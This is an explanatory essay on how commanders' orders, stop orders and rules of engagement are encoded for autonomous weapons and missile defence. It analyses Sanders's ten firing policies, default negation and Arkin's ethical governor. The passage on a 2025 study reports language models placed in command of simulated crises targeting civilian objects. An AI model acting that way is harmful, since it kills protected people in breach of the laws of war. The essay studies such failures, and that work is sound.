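# Encoding stop and override conditions in autonomous weapons, and why incomplete constraints fail

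## What a commander decides, and what a machine has to be told

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision after someone activates it. Some types are decades old, such as mines that detect submarines by sound and air-defence systems with an automatic mode for raids too large for a human crew to handle. Before using one, a commander decides what it may attack, where and for how long, when it must stop, and who may overrule it. Engineers and operators then turn those decisions into conditions that software can test against sensor data. A specification gap is any difference between what the commander meant and the encoded conditions.

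In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person picks the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, and autonomous if it finds its own target after a person activates it. The US military has restricted autonomous weapons to attacking only objects that match a library of approved targets, and to searching only an assigned area for an authorised time. Both restrictions are constraints, meaning conditions the system must satisfy whatever its task.

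How well such constraints work depends largely on the surroundings. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. According to Work, its risk of hitting the wrong target was extremely low because no civilian objects operated at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying munition for hunting missile launchers, also had a target library, and its search area was limited to 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let a human intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

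### Rules of engagement and commander's intent

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when, where, against whom and how force may be used. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), divides air defence ROE into six parts: the right of self-defence, the criteria for identifying aircraft, the orders to fire or stop, the weapons control status (how freely units may fire), the level of command that may authorise an attack, and the mode of control (whether headquarters approves each attack or only supervises).

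Rules of engagement (ROE) combine political, military and legal considerations, according to Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Military lawyers usually write them, and soldiers often get only a memory card with a simplified version. Vestner thinks ROE could govern military AI too, by setting a zone of use, time checks, and advance instructions to engage or not engage specific targets. But a simplified card is enough for soldiers partly because they add so much of their own knowledge and judgment, while software has only what somebody has put into it.

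Soldiers interpret orders in light of the commander's intent, which is the purpose of an operation and the result wanted. It guides them when the orders do not fit the situation. For example, a commander who wants to keep bombs off a supply depot without chasing an enemy who has given up might give the order "defend this area, do not fire on aircraft leaving it". An aircraft crosses the boundary on its way out, then turns back towards the depot. Read literally, the order protected the aircraft while it was leaving, but a gunner who knows the purpose will have kept tracking it, warned headquarters and prepared to fire.

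Or the departing aircraft launches a missile back at the battery. The order has no exception for this. A human crew doesn't need one, because the right of self-defence is part of all ROE whether or not it is stated in an order, but software has the exception only if someone writes it.

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes the same skill on the ground. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers weigh behaviour and context to judge which. A computer compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos acknowledges that soldiers also misjudge. In August 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Knowing the purpose of an order lets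 a person fix the order, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about who is out there.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, and he includes the sky. But the U.S. Army says its air defenders face "compressed detection-to-engagement timelines, congested airspace, and ambiguous air pictures".

### One order as five tests

An air-defence system keeps a running record, called a track, of each detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. To encode the order about the depot, a programmer might permit fire only on a tracked object that is inside the area, is not heading out, moves at the speed of an attacking aircraft, has not identified itself as friendly, and appears while the order is in force.

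Air defenders already do something similar. When they cannot positively identify an aircraft, they use what the Army calls procedural identification, which sorts aircraft by geography, altitude, heading, time and manoeuvre. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), published by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), lists radio words for some of these categories. An unknown aircraft that follows the agreed safe-passage procedures is a RIDER. One that breaks the rules on route, airspeed or altitude is a GOPHER. An OUTLAW has met the point-of-origin criteria, meaning it has come from somewhere suspicious. A computer could check whether an aircraft fits each category, but the result would not establish what the pilot intends to do.

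**Location.** The software compares the track's position with a boundary on a map, but the boundary is only a proxy for the depot. Some American air-to-surface missiles fly 100 nautical miles or more (ALSSA has a code word for them), and an enemy aircraft with a similar missile could hit the depot without coming near the boundary. A boundary with no upper altitude limit also includes airliners passing high overhead.

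Suppose the software treats an aircraft as leaving when its distance from the centre of the area is growing. If p is the aircraft's position measured from the centre and v is its velocity, the test is p · v > 0. A bomber flying straight across the area from north to south passes this test as soon as it crosses the centre, perhaps with its bombs still on board. The programmer can tighten the rule to count an aircraft as leaving only once it is outside the boundary, but then a harmless aircraft on its way out is not protected until it crosses the boundary.

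"Leaving" in the commander's order was partly about intention. American pilots have two words for turning away from a fight. BUGOUT means separating with no intent to return, and EXTEND means gaining distance or speed in order to come back. A radar may well show the same thing in both cases for the first several seconds.

Speed helps distinguish a fast jet from a helicopter, but not a friendly jet from a hostile one. A fighter returning home may fly as fast as one on its way to attack. If the software ignores objects below a minimum speed to spare light aircraft, it will also ignore slow attack drones.

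**Identity.** Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since its transponder may be broken or it may be a neutral aircraft without the right equipment. The U.S. Army's short-range air defence manual, *FM 3-01.44* (2022), still lists a wrong or missing reply among the considerations for declaring a target hostile. Recognising the type of aircraft may not help either, because both sides may fly the same one.

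So the programmer has to choose a default, which is what the system does when it receives no instruction or cannot evaluate a condition. Air defenders make the same choice through the weapons control status. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may fire only on targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire on anything they have not positively identified as friendly, which includes unidentified aircraft.

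As a spoken code word, "hostile" means an enemy on whom the ROE authorise fire. ALSSA warns against confusing this with "hostile" as an identity label in the data links between units. A programmer who treated the data-link label as clearance to shoot would give the weapon permission to fire that nobody had authorised.

**Time.** A commander might never tell a crew when an order expires, because the crew will ask, but software needs an expiry time and a limit on the age of its data. When sensors lose an aircraft, crews call it FADED and pass on its last known position. Someone has to decide how many seconds the system may keep treating that aircraft as inside the area. They might also set an abort condition, a predefined situation in which the weapon must break off by itself, such as when a track has been missing for too long.

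### The stop orders of air defence

A stop order is a human command, given during an operation, to end or prevent an attack. American air defence has several, and they differ most in what happens to a missile already launched. The definitions below come from ALSSA's manual of April 2025, the latest edition listed on ALSSA's *Brevity* (2025) page. A working group on the next edition was due to meet in May 2026.

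| Order | New launches | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ABORT | Stop: the attack ends before weapons release | The definition does not cover them |
| CEASE ENGAGEMENT | Stop against the specified target; others remain open to attack | Continue to intercept |
| CEASE FIRE | Stop, and no new firing may begin; tracking continues | Continue to intercept |
| HOLD FIRE | Stop against the designated target | Destroy them |

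Only HOLD FIRE applies to missiles already in flight, and ALSSA's entry notes that CEASE FIRE does not. The U.S. Army qualifies HOLD FIRE by requiring units to prevent missiles in flight from intercepting only "if technically possible". A missile that can neither receive a command nor destroy itself will continue despite the order, so for that missile HOLD FIRE achieves no more than CEASE ENGAGEMENT.

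The two orders also serve different purposes. Air defenders use HOLD FIRE mainly to protect friendly and neutral aircraft, and normally use CEASE FIRE for the more routine task of keeping two weapon systems from attacking the same target. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft, which is the kind of loss HOLD FIRE is meant to prevent. If an officer sees a friendly jet under attack and calls "cease fire", the order allows a missile already in flight to continue toward the jet.

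Patriot and THAAD, two American missile-defence systems, have a further order for their automatic mode, ENGAGE HOLD, which prevents the system from automatically attacking a specified target. It too has no effect on missiles already in flight.

The definition of ABORT has narrowed since 2002. The Air Land Sea Application Center's (now ALSSA's) *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002) defined it as a call to "cease action/attack/event/mission". The center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2020) limits it to ending an attack "prior to weapons release", and the 2025 edition keeps that limit. A programmer working from the 2002 wording could reasonably have made "abort" apply to a weapon in flight, which the current wording does not support.

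The definition of CEASE ENGAGEMENT became slightly less clear between 2020 and 2025. The 2020 entry applied the sentence about missiles in flight to air-defence units, but the 2025 entry puts it under a meaning for air-to-air combat. The Army's manuals still apply it to air defence. They also treat CEASE ENGAGEMENT and CEASE FIRE as the same order, which applies to a designated target, whereas ALSSA defines CEASE FIRE as a general halt. Allies also need to check HOLD FIRE and CEASE ENGAGEMENT, because ALSSA marks its meanings of both as different from NATO's.

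People can often settle such differences in a briefing. *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test*, a guide for test crews, recommends doing this for urgent calls because aircrew and range staff learned the words in different settings. It warns especially about TERMINATE, which ends a local engagement in air combat training but could mean something much more drastic when a test vehicle carries a flight termination system. The guide suggests saying CEASE TEST instead. A machine that has to act on any of these words needs one meaning for each, and the people giving the orders need to know what that meaning is.

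An order also has to reach its recipient. When an Army air-defence unit loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility and acts on the existing ROE and the last orders received. The Army calls this autonomous operations, a term unrelated to autonomous weapons. During link loss, an interruption of communication with its operator, an autonomous weapon can act only on its encoded conditions and its default.

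### The time budget

A stop order that reaches the weapon may still come too late. The time budget measures how much room there is, counting from the first sign that the attack is wrong:

time budget = time to impact − (noticing + deciding + transmitting + weapon response)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an interceptor will hit in 60 seconds. The operator takes 15 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 25 to decide, the order takes 5 seconds to reach the interceptor, and the interceptor takes 5 to respond. That leaves 60 − (15 + 25 + 5 + 5) = 10 seconds to spare. If the operator must first ask a superior, and the call takes 15 seconds, the interceptor hits 5 seconds before it can respond to the order.

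Those 10 seconds exist only if a missile in flight can receive the order and act on it. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the launch comes 20 seconds after the first sign of trouble. HOLD FIRE takes effect at second 50 and destroys the missile with 10 seconds to spare. CEASE FIRE has to take effect before the launch, so the same 50 seconds of human and technical delay make it 30 seconds too late.

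Commanders feel the same pressure when they authorise fire. The Army delegates the authority to attack rockets and small drones to the lowest level its rules allow, because these attacks cannot wait for permission to come down the chain of command. There is unlikely to be time for a long discussion about stopping, either.

### Three sources of failure

If a rule is missing a condition, a weapon can attack something its commander wanted to spare. The rule for the depot didn't cover an aircraft that turns back, or one that shoots as it leaves. Software can meet all its written requirements and still have such a gap, because the requirements themselves are incomplete. Testing against them won't reveal the missing case, so someone has to think of it.

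Another source is **a condition the sensors cannot evaluate**. The commander could rewrite the order as "do not fire on aircraft that have given up the attack", which is closer to what he meant, but radar measures only position and motion, so the programmer would have to go back to using heading as a substitute. IFF has a milder form of the problem, since it usually works but a transponder can fail. Better sensors may help. Where they don't, the fate of an unknown aircraft depends on whether the system fires or holds fire by default.

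The last is **a stop order that comes too late**. Someone sees the mistake and orders a stop, but the missile is too close or cannot receive the order. The law of armed conflict may require the attacker to cancel the attack, but that duty doesn't give them more time to do it. The remedies are fewer steps between the first doubt and the order, or a weapon that can still respond to orders after launch.

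An accident may require more than one failure. For example, a friendly jet with a dead transponder might return along a route that nobody entered in the software, and the operator might recognise the pilot's voice only five seconds before impact. A working transponder would have saved the jet, as would entering the route or giving the operator another half-minute.

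## Ten written firing rules for missile defence

In *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Joshua Sanders (2009) wrote ten rules that a computer would use to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. Sanders, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, thought missile defence was too fast for people to take part in the decision except by overriding the system, which means replacing its decision with their own. He designed an architecture and sample rules but did not build the system, and he left the question of whether it could reasonably be built to later research.

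The core of the design is a "Rules of Engagement Unit" that outputs Shoot, Don't Shoot or Wait. Its rule base stores the rules, and its inference engine applies them to incoming data. What Sanders calls domain knowledge is the unit's structured record of sensors, weapons, countries and chains of command. An operator watches from a console and can add, change or delete rules.

If an infrared sensor detects a launch, the unit looks up the heat signature in its domain knowledge to identify the type of missile and the country it came from. It then checks the rules and passes its answer to the battle manager, the software that carries out the engagement.

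In Sanders's worked example, a radar detects a threat and the unit looks for a weapon with enough range to act against the country behind it. The weapon with that range is an intercontinental ballistic missile, which is built to hit ground targets and is no use for stopping another missile. This is probably a slip in a sample, but the ten rules would not prevent it, because none requires the weapon to be an interceptor, although one mentions an interceptor's chance of success.

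### The ten policies

Sanders worked from four scenarios: an attack during a period of known tension, a surprise attack, a missile nobody can identify, and a launch that turns out to be harmless. He had no combat experience with such a system to draw on, so he kept the scenarios simple. The table paraphrases the policies he derived from the scenarios and adds a question that each policy leaves open.

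| Policy | Shoot if | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three sources supply intercept data | Do three sensors sharing one data feed count as three? |
| 1b | Two sources do, and an authorised operator approves | How long does the system wait for the operator? |
| 2 | The target is an identified threat with known coordinates, time, speed and weapon type | Who or what identifies it as a threat? |
| 3 | The engagement falls inside a preset window, stored as latitudes and longitudes | Does the window also cover falling debris? |
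| 4 | The engagement is a set distance (300 miles, for example) from foreign territory other than the enemy's | Do allies under the system's protection count as foreign? |
| 5 | Someone or something has validated the location or tracking data | Against what? |
| 6 | The database is no more than 10 days old | Does changing one entry count as an update? |
| 7 | The calculated chance of success is at least 80 percent | For each interceptor, or for all those fired together? |
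| 8 | The identified weapon behaves as the database predicts | How much deviation is acceptable? |
| 9 | The system can identify a threat, or an apparent non-threat proves to be one | What makes something a threat? |
| 10 | Higher command does not override the system | By when? |

A programmer and the right officer could settle several of these questions in an afternoon. Policy 6 is nearly complete, though Sanders notes that its ten-day limit might need to be one or two days in a busy theatre. Policy 9 is much less complete, because it requires the system to shoot at threats but gives no test for identifying them.

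### "Shoot if" and "shoot only if"

Every policy begins "Shoot if". In ordinary logic, "shoot if A" and "shoot if B" together mean that either A or B is enough. On that reading, Policy 6 lets the system fire because somebody updated the database last week, even if there is no missile. Policy 10 lets it fire whenever the Secretary of Defense has not objected, which is true nearly all the time.

Sanders clearly didn't mean this, since he describes the policies as constraints, and in his worked example Policy 1 has to be met before the system can act. But he also translated a few policies into sample rules for the inference engine, each with its own action. Suppose two sources report a missile with full tracking data, and no operator has approved the shot. The rule for Policy 1b gives Don't Shoot, while the rule for Policy 2 gives Shoot. Neither takes priority, and Sanders leaves resolving such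 conflicts to future work.

The obvious repair is to require everything:

shoot only if (1 or 1b) and 2 and 3 and 4 and 5 and 6 and 7 and 8 and 9 and 10

This version is much less likely to fire by mistake, but it would often hold fire when a commander wanted to shoot. A database 11 days old would shut down the whole defence. A missile of unknown type would do the same, because Policy 2 requires the type and Policy 8 requires the missile to behave as that type should. Yet an unidentified missile is one of the four cases Sanders derived the rules from.

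Policy 4 would forbid some of the intercepts the system is meant to make. Sanders wants the system to protect the United States and its allies, but the last part of a missile's flight towards an ally is within 300 miles of that ally's territory, and usually over it. The rule would also forbid a late intercept over Detroit, because the city is across a river from Canada.

Sanders writes that a defender who stops 99 percent of the missiles has still failed, because the one that gets through can be disastrous. Yet if the only interceptor in range has a 60 percent chance of success, Policy 7's 80 percent rule forbids firing it, which leaves no chance of stopping the missile. Two such interceptors fired together would have an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if their failures are independent, but the rule would permit this only if the threshold applies to the pair rather than to each interceptor.

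Conditions that are sensible individually can together stop a system from firing when it should. Suppose that in a genuine attack each of ten conditions holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All ten then hold only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real conditions would overlap, which would raise that figure, but each added condition could still prevent the system from firing.

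The ten policies also leave out the right of self-defence. If a missile were heading straight for a ship, with two sensors tracking it and the operator away from the console, the rules would require the ship to hold fire.

A good rule engineer would sort the policies before combining them. Some should be absolute, such as a ban on engagements over a crowded city. An old database might call for only a warning to the operator. The 80 percent threshold could apply only when there will be time for a better shot later. Self-defence needs a separate rule with its own priority.

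### No rule produces Wait

Sanders lists Wait among the unit's three possible answers, but no policy leads to it. All ten lead to Shoot, and only the sample rule for Policy 1b leads to Don't Shoot. If the conditions for shooting aren't met, the rules don't specify whether the system should refuse or keep looking.

Sanders's policies never distinguish "false" from "unknown". *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (Slota, Baláž and Leite, 2014) gives an example of a program that has to. Its rules for a railway crossing are to cross if there is evidence that no train is coming, wait if there is evidence of a train, and listen if there is no evidence either way.

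For missile defence, each condition could be true, false or unknown. The unit would return Shoot if all the required conditions are true, Don't Shoot if any is false, and Wait if none is false but at least one is unknown. A condition would also count as unknown if reports about it contradict each other. In Sanders's fourth scenario, sensors indicate a launch but intelligence indicates something harmless. Sanders would have the operator consider the source of the data before shooting, and Wait gives the operator a chance to do so.

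After a train has passed, the railway program must also return to having no evidence about whether a train is coming. If it instead recorded "no train is coming", it might cross in front of a second train. Similarly, once an interceptor has destroyed a missile, the unit should discard the approval and threat assessment for that missile before it considers the next.

But a missile keeps coming while the system waits. By the last moment when launching an interceptor could still work, Wait must become either Shoot or Don't Shoot. Somebody has to choose which in advance, so the rules still need a default even with Wait as a third answer.

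### When silence counts as consent

That choice is implicit in Policy 10, which lets the system shoot if higher command does not override it. Sanders gives the example of an engagement in the Pacific that the Secretary of Defense could stop, but sets no deadline for the override. The condition is therefore already true when a sensor detects a launch, before anyone has had time to object.

Adding a deadline would turn this into a veto, where the system attacks unless it receives an order not to within a set time. But the system still could not determine why it had received no override. The Secretary may have read the alert and agreed, may still be on the phone to an adviser, may never have received the alert, or may have ordered a stop that got lost.

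Logic programmers call this kind of condition default negation. "Not override" is true whenever the program cannot prove that there is an override. Strong negation requires positive evidence that there is none. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains the difference with a bus at a railway crossing. Under default negation, the bus may cross simply because it has no information about a train. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, in which the bus carries schoolchildren, calls this rule "a dangerous statement". Strong negation would keep the bus waiting until someone has established that no train is coming.

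Navies do treat silence as consent, and it can work well. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes "command by veto", in which a senior officer delegates authority within defined limits and the subordinate exercises it in the senior officer's presence. Presence matters because an officer who is in the room, has heard the report and says nothing has probably agreed. Policy 10 also treats silence as consent but doesn't require presence, so the Secretary of Defense could be on the other side of the world.

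Under Policy 1b, by contrast, the result is Don't Shoot if the operator says nothing about a shot based on two sources. Sanders uses the word "override" both for the operator's approval, a positive override that permits a shot the system would have refused, and for the Secretary's order, a negative override that forbids a shot it would have taken. Storing both in a single yes-or-no field would make two-source shots impossible, because Policy 1b requires the field to be yes and Policy 10 requires it to be no.

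Sanders does require every message to report whether its transmission succeeded or failed, so the unit would know if its alert had not reached headquarters. But a delivery receipt doesn't show that anyone read the alert, and the unit can't know about a reply that never reached it.

The safer rule requires positive permission:

**Policy 10, rewritten:** shoot only if an authorised officer's permission for this engagement has arrived and is still valid.

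Permission to fire needs to expire quickly. Otherwise, an officer who changed their mind would have to send a cancellation, which could get lost just as the original override could. If each permission lasts ten seconds and the officer has to keep renewing it, the authority to fire ends within ten seconds of the link breaking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar default for military AI, under which the system may use force only if each designated officer's check returns "allow".

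However, a lost message now blocks a defence that everyone wanted. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 alerts pass all the other policies and the link to the commander fails for one in ten. If reached, the commander would permit fire at every real attack and forbid it for every false alarm.

| | Unwanted shots if silence permits fire | Attacks left unanswered if silence forbids fire |
|---|---|---|
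| Peacetime: 990 false alarms, 10 attacks | 99 | 1 |
| Wartime: 10 false alarms, 990 attacks | 1 | 99 |

The counts alone are not enough to choose a default, because some errors are worse than others. An interceptor wasted over the ocean costs only money, but one that hits an airliner or another country's space launch could start a war, and a single nuclear warhead that gets through could kill more people than either. A more reliable link reduces all four counts in the same proportion, so it limits the damage but doesn't show which default is better.

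An enemy can exploit either default by jamming the link. If the system must hold fire when it receives no message from its operator, jamming switches off the defence. If it may fire without a message, jamming removes the operator's veto, and the enemy might then provoke a shot with a decoy. Weapons already in service also need one of these defaults for when they lose contact with their operators.

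Holding fire has led to deaths. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) describe the drone strike that killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, in January 2024. The drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The cause was confusion about the drone's identity rather than a lost message, but a missile-defence system that held fire while a communication link was broken could fail in the same way on a larger scale.

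Gopalaswamy and Dant write about Golden Dome, the missile shield the United States is developing. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automatic as the threat grows. That fits the table above, where the better default changes between peace and war. But Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has grown, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. Seventeen years after Sanders's thesis, the companies building the interceptors are also still waiting for someone to specify the rule connecting sensor to shooter. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that none of the contracts awarded so far covers it.

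### Why "threat" and "hostile intent" resist encoding

All these repairs concern how the conditions fit together, and the words inside them are harder to fix. Policies 2 and 9 both rely on the word "threat". In rules of engagement for people, a similar job often falls to "hostile intent", which means roughly that someone is about to use force. Sanders's domain knowledge can link a radar signature to a type of missile, but it cannot supply an intention. (Later work at the same school used ontologies, formal descriptions of terms and their relations, to check mission orders before launch.)

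Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point gives three reasons in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) why machines have trouble following the laws of war. He does not discuss the term "hostile intent", but all three reasons apply to it.

Rules can require, permit or forbid an action, and they range from concrete to abstract. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while others cover countless situations. Policy 6 is concrete, since a computer only has to compare two dates. A rule about hostile intent is abstract because it covers a missile launch, a fighter's sudden turn and a car that won't stop, and no single measurement is common to all three. Sanders gives every policy the same "Shoot if" form, which hides how much judgement some of them need.

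**Making a rule precise can change its meaning.** International law requires "reasonable" precautions to spare civilians, and Schieman points out that the rule's whole force depends on that word. He tells his son "don't hit people" but probably means "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", or something close to it. He struggles to state the exceptions exactly. "Unless strictly necessary" covers them all but is as vague as what he started with. An engineer who replaces "hostile intent" with "fast approach and no radio reply" gets a rule that a computer can test, but it also fits an airliner with a broken radio.

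**The rules have to be weighed together.** Schieman gives the example of vehicles carrying the wounded, which the Geneva Conventions protect if they are marked as medical. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even those that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used them to recover weapons. Firing on one may be legal and still defeat the purpose of the protection, so a soldier has to consider both rules and the situation. Judging hostile intent also depends on the situation. A jet turning towards a warship might mean little during a joint exercise but a great deal an hour after a declaration of war.

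Schieman considers the objection that a weapon doesn't need to understand the law as long as its behaviour complies, so engineers could train it on examples of lawful conduct. He replies that such a machine would learn something close to "never target civilians", but no one could confirm that it had learned exactly that. He adds that trained systems do poorly on cases unlike their training data.

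Language models have since become very good at the text of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best scored about 95 percent, and the strongest models were also reliable on hostile intent. But one sample question states that the model's unit "identifies hostile intent" and then asks how much force the unit may use, so the model doesn't have to make the harder judgement of whether the intent is hostile.

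Models did much worse when they had to apply the rules throughout a whole crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three models in command during 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. These were older models with no special preparation for the task, so the figures are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. But they show that a high score on the rules is weak evidence that a model will follow them.

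A recent system resembles Sanders's design, with a language model in place of the inference engine. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) wrote rules in plain English for drones and ground robots guarding a simulated checkpoint. They gave the rules priorities and added a default that Sanders lacked, under which the robots watch and defend if a situation is ambiguous. With the best of four models, the system handled all ten test commands correctly, taking about four seconds on average. But the rules still don't define "hostile intent". The system also has Schieman's third difficulty, because for each command, software gives the model only the three rules whose wording is most similar, so the model could miss a relevant rule that is worded differently.

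Missile defence is one of the easier cases because a ballistic missile's path depends mostly on gravity once its engine has burned out, so radar can predict roughly where it will land. An engineer could therefore replace "threat" in Policy 9 with "will land inside the defended area". This rule would not distinguish an attack from a test missile that has strayed off course, but a commander would probably want to stop both. There is no equivalent rule for the unknown vehicle approaching the checkpoint, because its path depends on what the driver decides.

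## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and its two overrides

Sanders did not specify how his ten rules should combine. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was already working on a design that specifies this. Between 2006 and 2009, he and his students developed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack a robot is about to make and blocks any that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, the US Army paid for the work with a three-year grant of $300,000.

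The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor either passes the command on or replaces it with a non-lethal one. It also reports which rule blocked the attack, so the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

There are two kinds of rule. Prohibitions forbid attacks, for example on hospitals, and come from the laws of war or the ROE. Obligations require attacks, for example on enemy convoys, and come from the ROE for the mission. They combine like this:

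may fire = no active prohibition is true AND at least one active obligation is true

The robot therefore may not attack a target just because doing so is legal. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan also require an obligation to attack, because it helps establish who is responsible for a shot. Someone wrote the obligation, and the operator accepted it. The requirement also means that the robot holds fire unless someone has told it to attack that kind of target. Sanders's rules had no such default.

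### A constraint written out in full

Each constraint is a record with some fields for people and others for the program. The table shows the fields, with one of the team's examples.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether it applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
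| Full description | The rule in ordinary language | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | The legal principle involved, which sets the order of checking | Missing from the published example |
| Logical form | The condition the program tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target as the kind it may attack. This prohibition blocks an attack on a discriminated target that is close to a cultural landmark.

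The full description protects cultural property itself, but the logical form protects anything near it. The robot would therefore not attack a tank parked beside a museum, even if a small missile could destroy the tank without damaging the museum. This mismatch makes the robot more cautious, but a mismatch in another constraint could allow an attack that the description forbids, and an operator who read only the description would not notice.

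The whole condition is also false if the robot has not identified the target, so the prohibition does not apply even in the middle of a cemetery. This is harmless in normal use, because the governor checks identification separately and holds fire if the target is unidentified. It could matter when a human overrides the governor.

### From a proposed attack to a shot

The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

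1. Check the identification. The robot's perception software supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set before the mission, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better look.
2. Check the prohibitions. If any is true, the robot holds fire, reports and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
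3. Check the obligations. If none is true, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. Search for a proportionate way to attack.
5. Fire.

Step 4 starts with the most effective weapon for the target. The software tries each position from which that weapon could destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition. It then estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for each remaining position and keeps the one with the least harm.

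Whether that harm is acceptable depends on the target's military necessity, which people rate from 1 to 5. The software accepts no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and it stops when none is left. The team made up these levels for its demonstrations. Level 5 is still worrying because "high" has no upper limit, and the law has no category of target important enough to justify unlimited civilian deaths.

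The pseudocode that the team published in 2009 contained a specification gap of its own. It had a line to "optimize proportionality" followed by a line to engage the target, with no instruction for what to do if the robot found no proportionate attack. The accompanying text specified that the governor should block the attack in that case, but a programmer who worked only from the pseudocode could have built a robot that fired anyway. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later published a version in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that included the missing condition.

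### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its robot simulator. In one scenario, a drone is allowed to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. It finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones. The team had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so it orders a strike.

The governor's software stores its information as a list of assertions: the target is in a kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The last assertion meets the condition for the cultural prohibition, so the governor blocks the strike and reports the reason. The drone then continues its mission.

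The scenario was inspired by a real event in 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor reached the same result, but because of the cemetery; it had no information about the funeral. If the Taliban had been burying a comrade in an unmarked field, none of the team's published prohibitions would have applied.

Another scenario tests proportionality. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and it finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejects every position from which a bomb would damage either building. It then permits an attack from a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

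The convoy's military necessity was 2, which allows low collateral damage. If somebody had entered 1 before the flight, the governor would have rejected that bombing position.

Using the Hellfires might have spared the taxi. In the team's invented data, a bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20 percent chance but endangers civilians only within 20 feet. Firing all four Hellfires would give about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) if their failures are independent, and a commander might well prefer that to killing a taxi driver. The published procedure doesn't evaluate this option because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position.

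### Accepting responsibility before the mission

The responsibility advisor is a separate program that the operator must complete before launch. The operator enters their name, military ID and date of last training, which the program checks against a server. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has approved. They then read and accept the mission's obligations one at a time, with case studies from the news. Next they read and accept any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

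Constraints that encode the laws of war stay in the system from one mission to the next, and changing them requires permission from two people. The advisor doesn't show the operator unchanged constraints, because training should have covered them. An operator who has since forgotten a prohibition would get no reminder of it.

The acceptance screens show plain-language descriptions of the rules, while the governor runs their logical forms. An operator could therefore type their name at the end, accepting responsibility for a rule that forbids attacks on cultural property, without learning how close "proximity" is. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the ROE and to those who translate them into code, and they call for testing the result.

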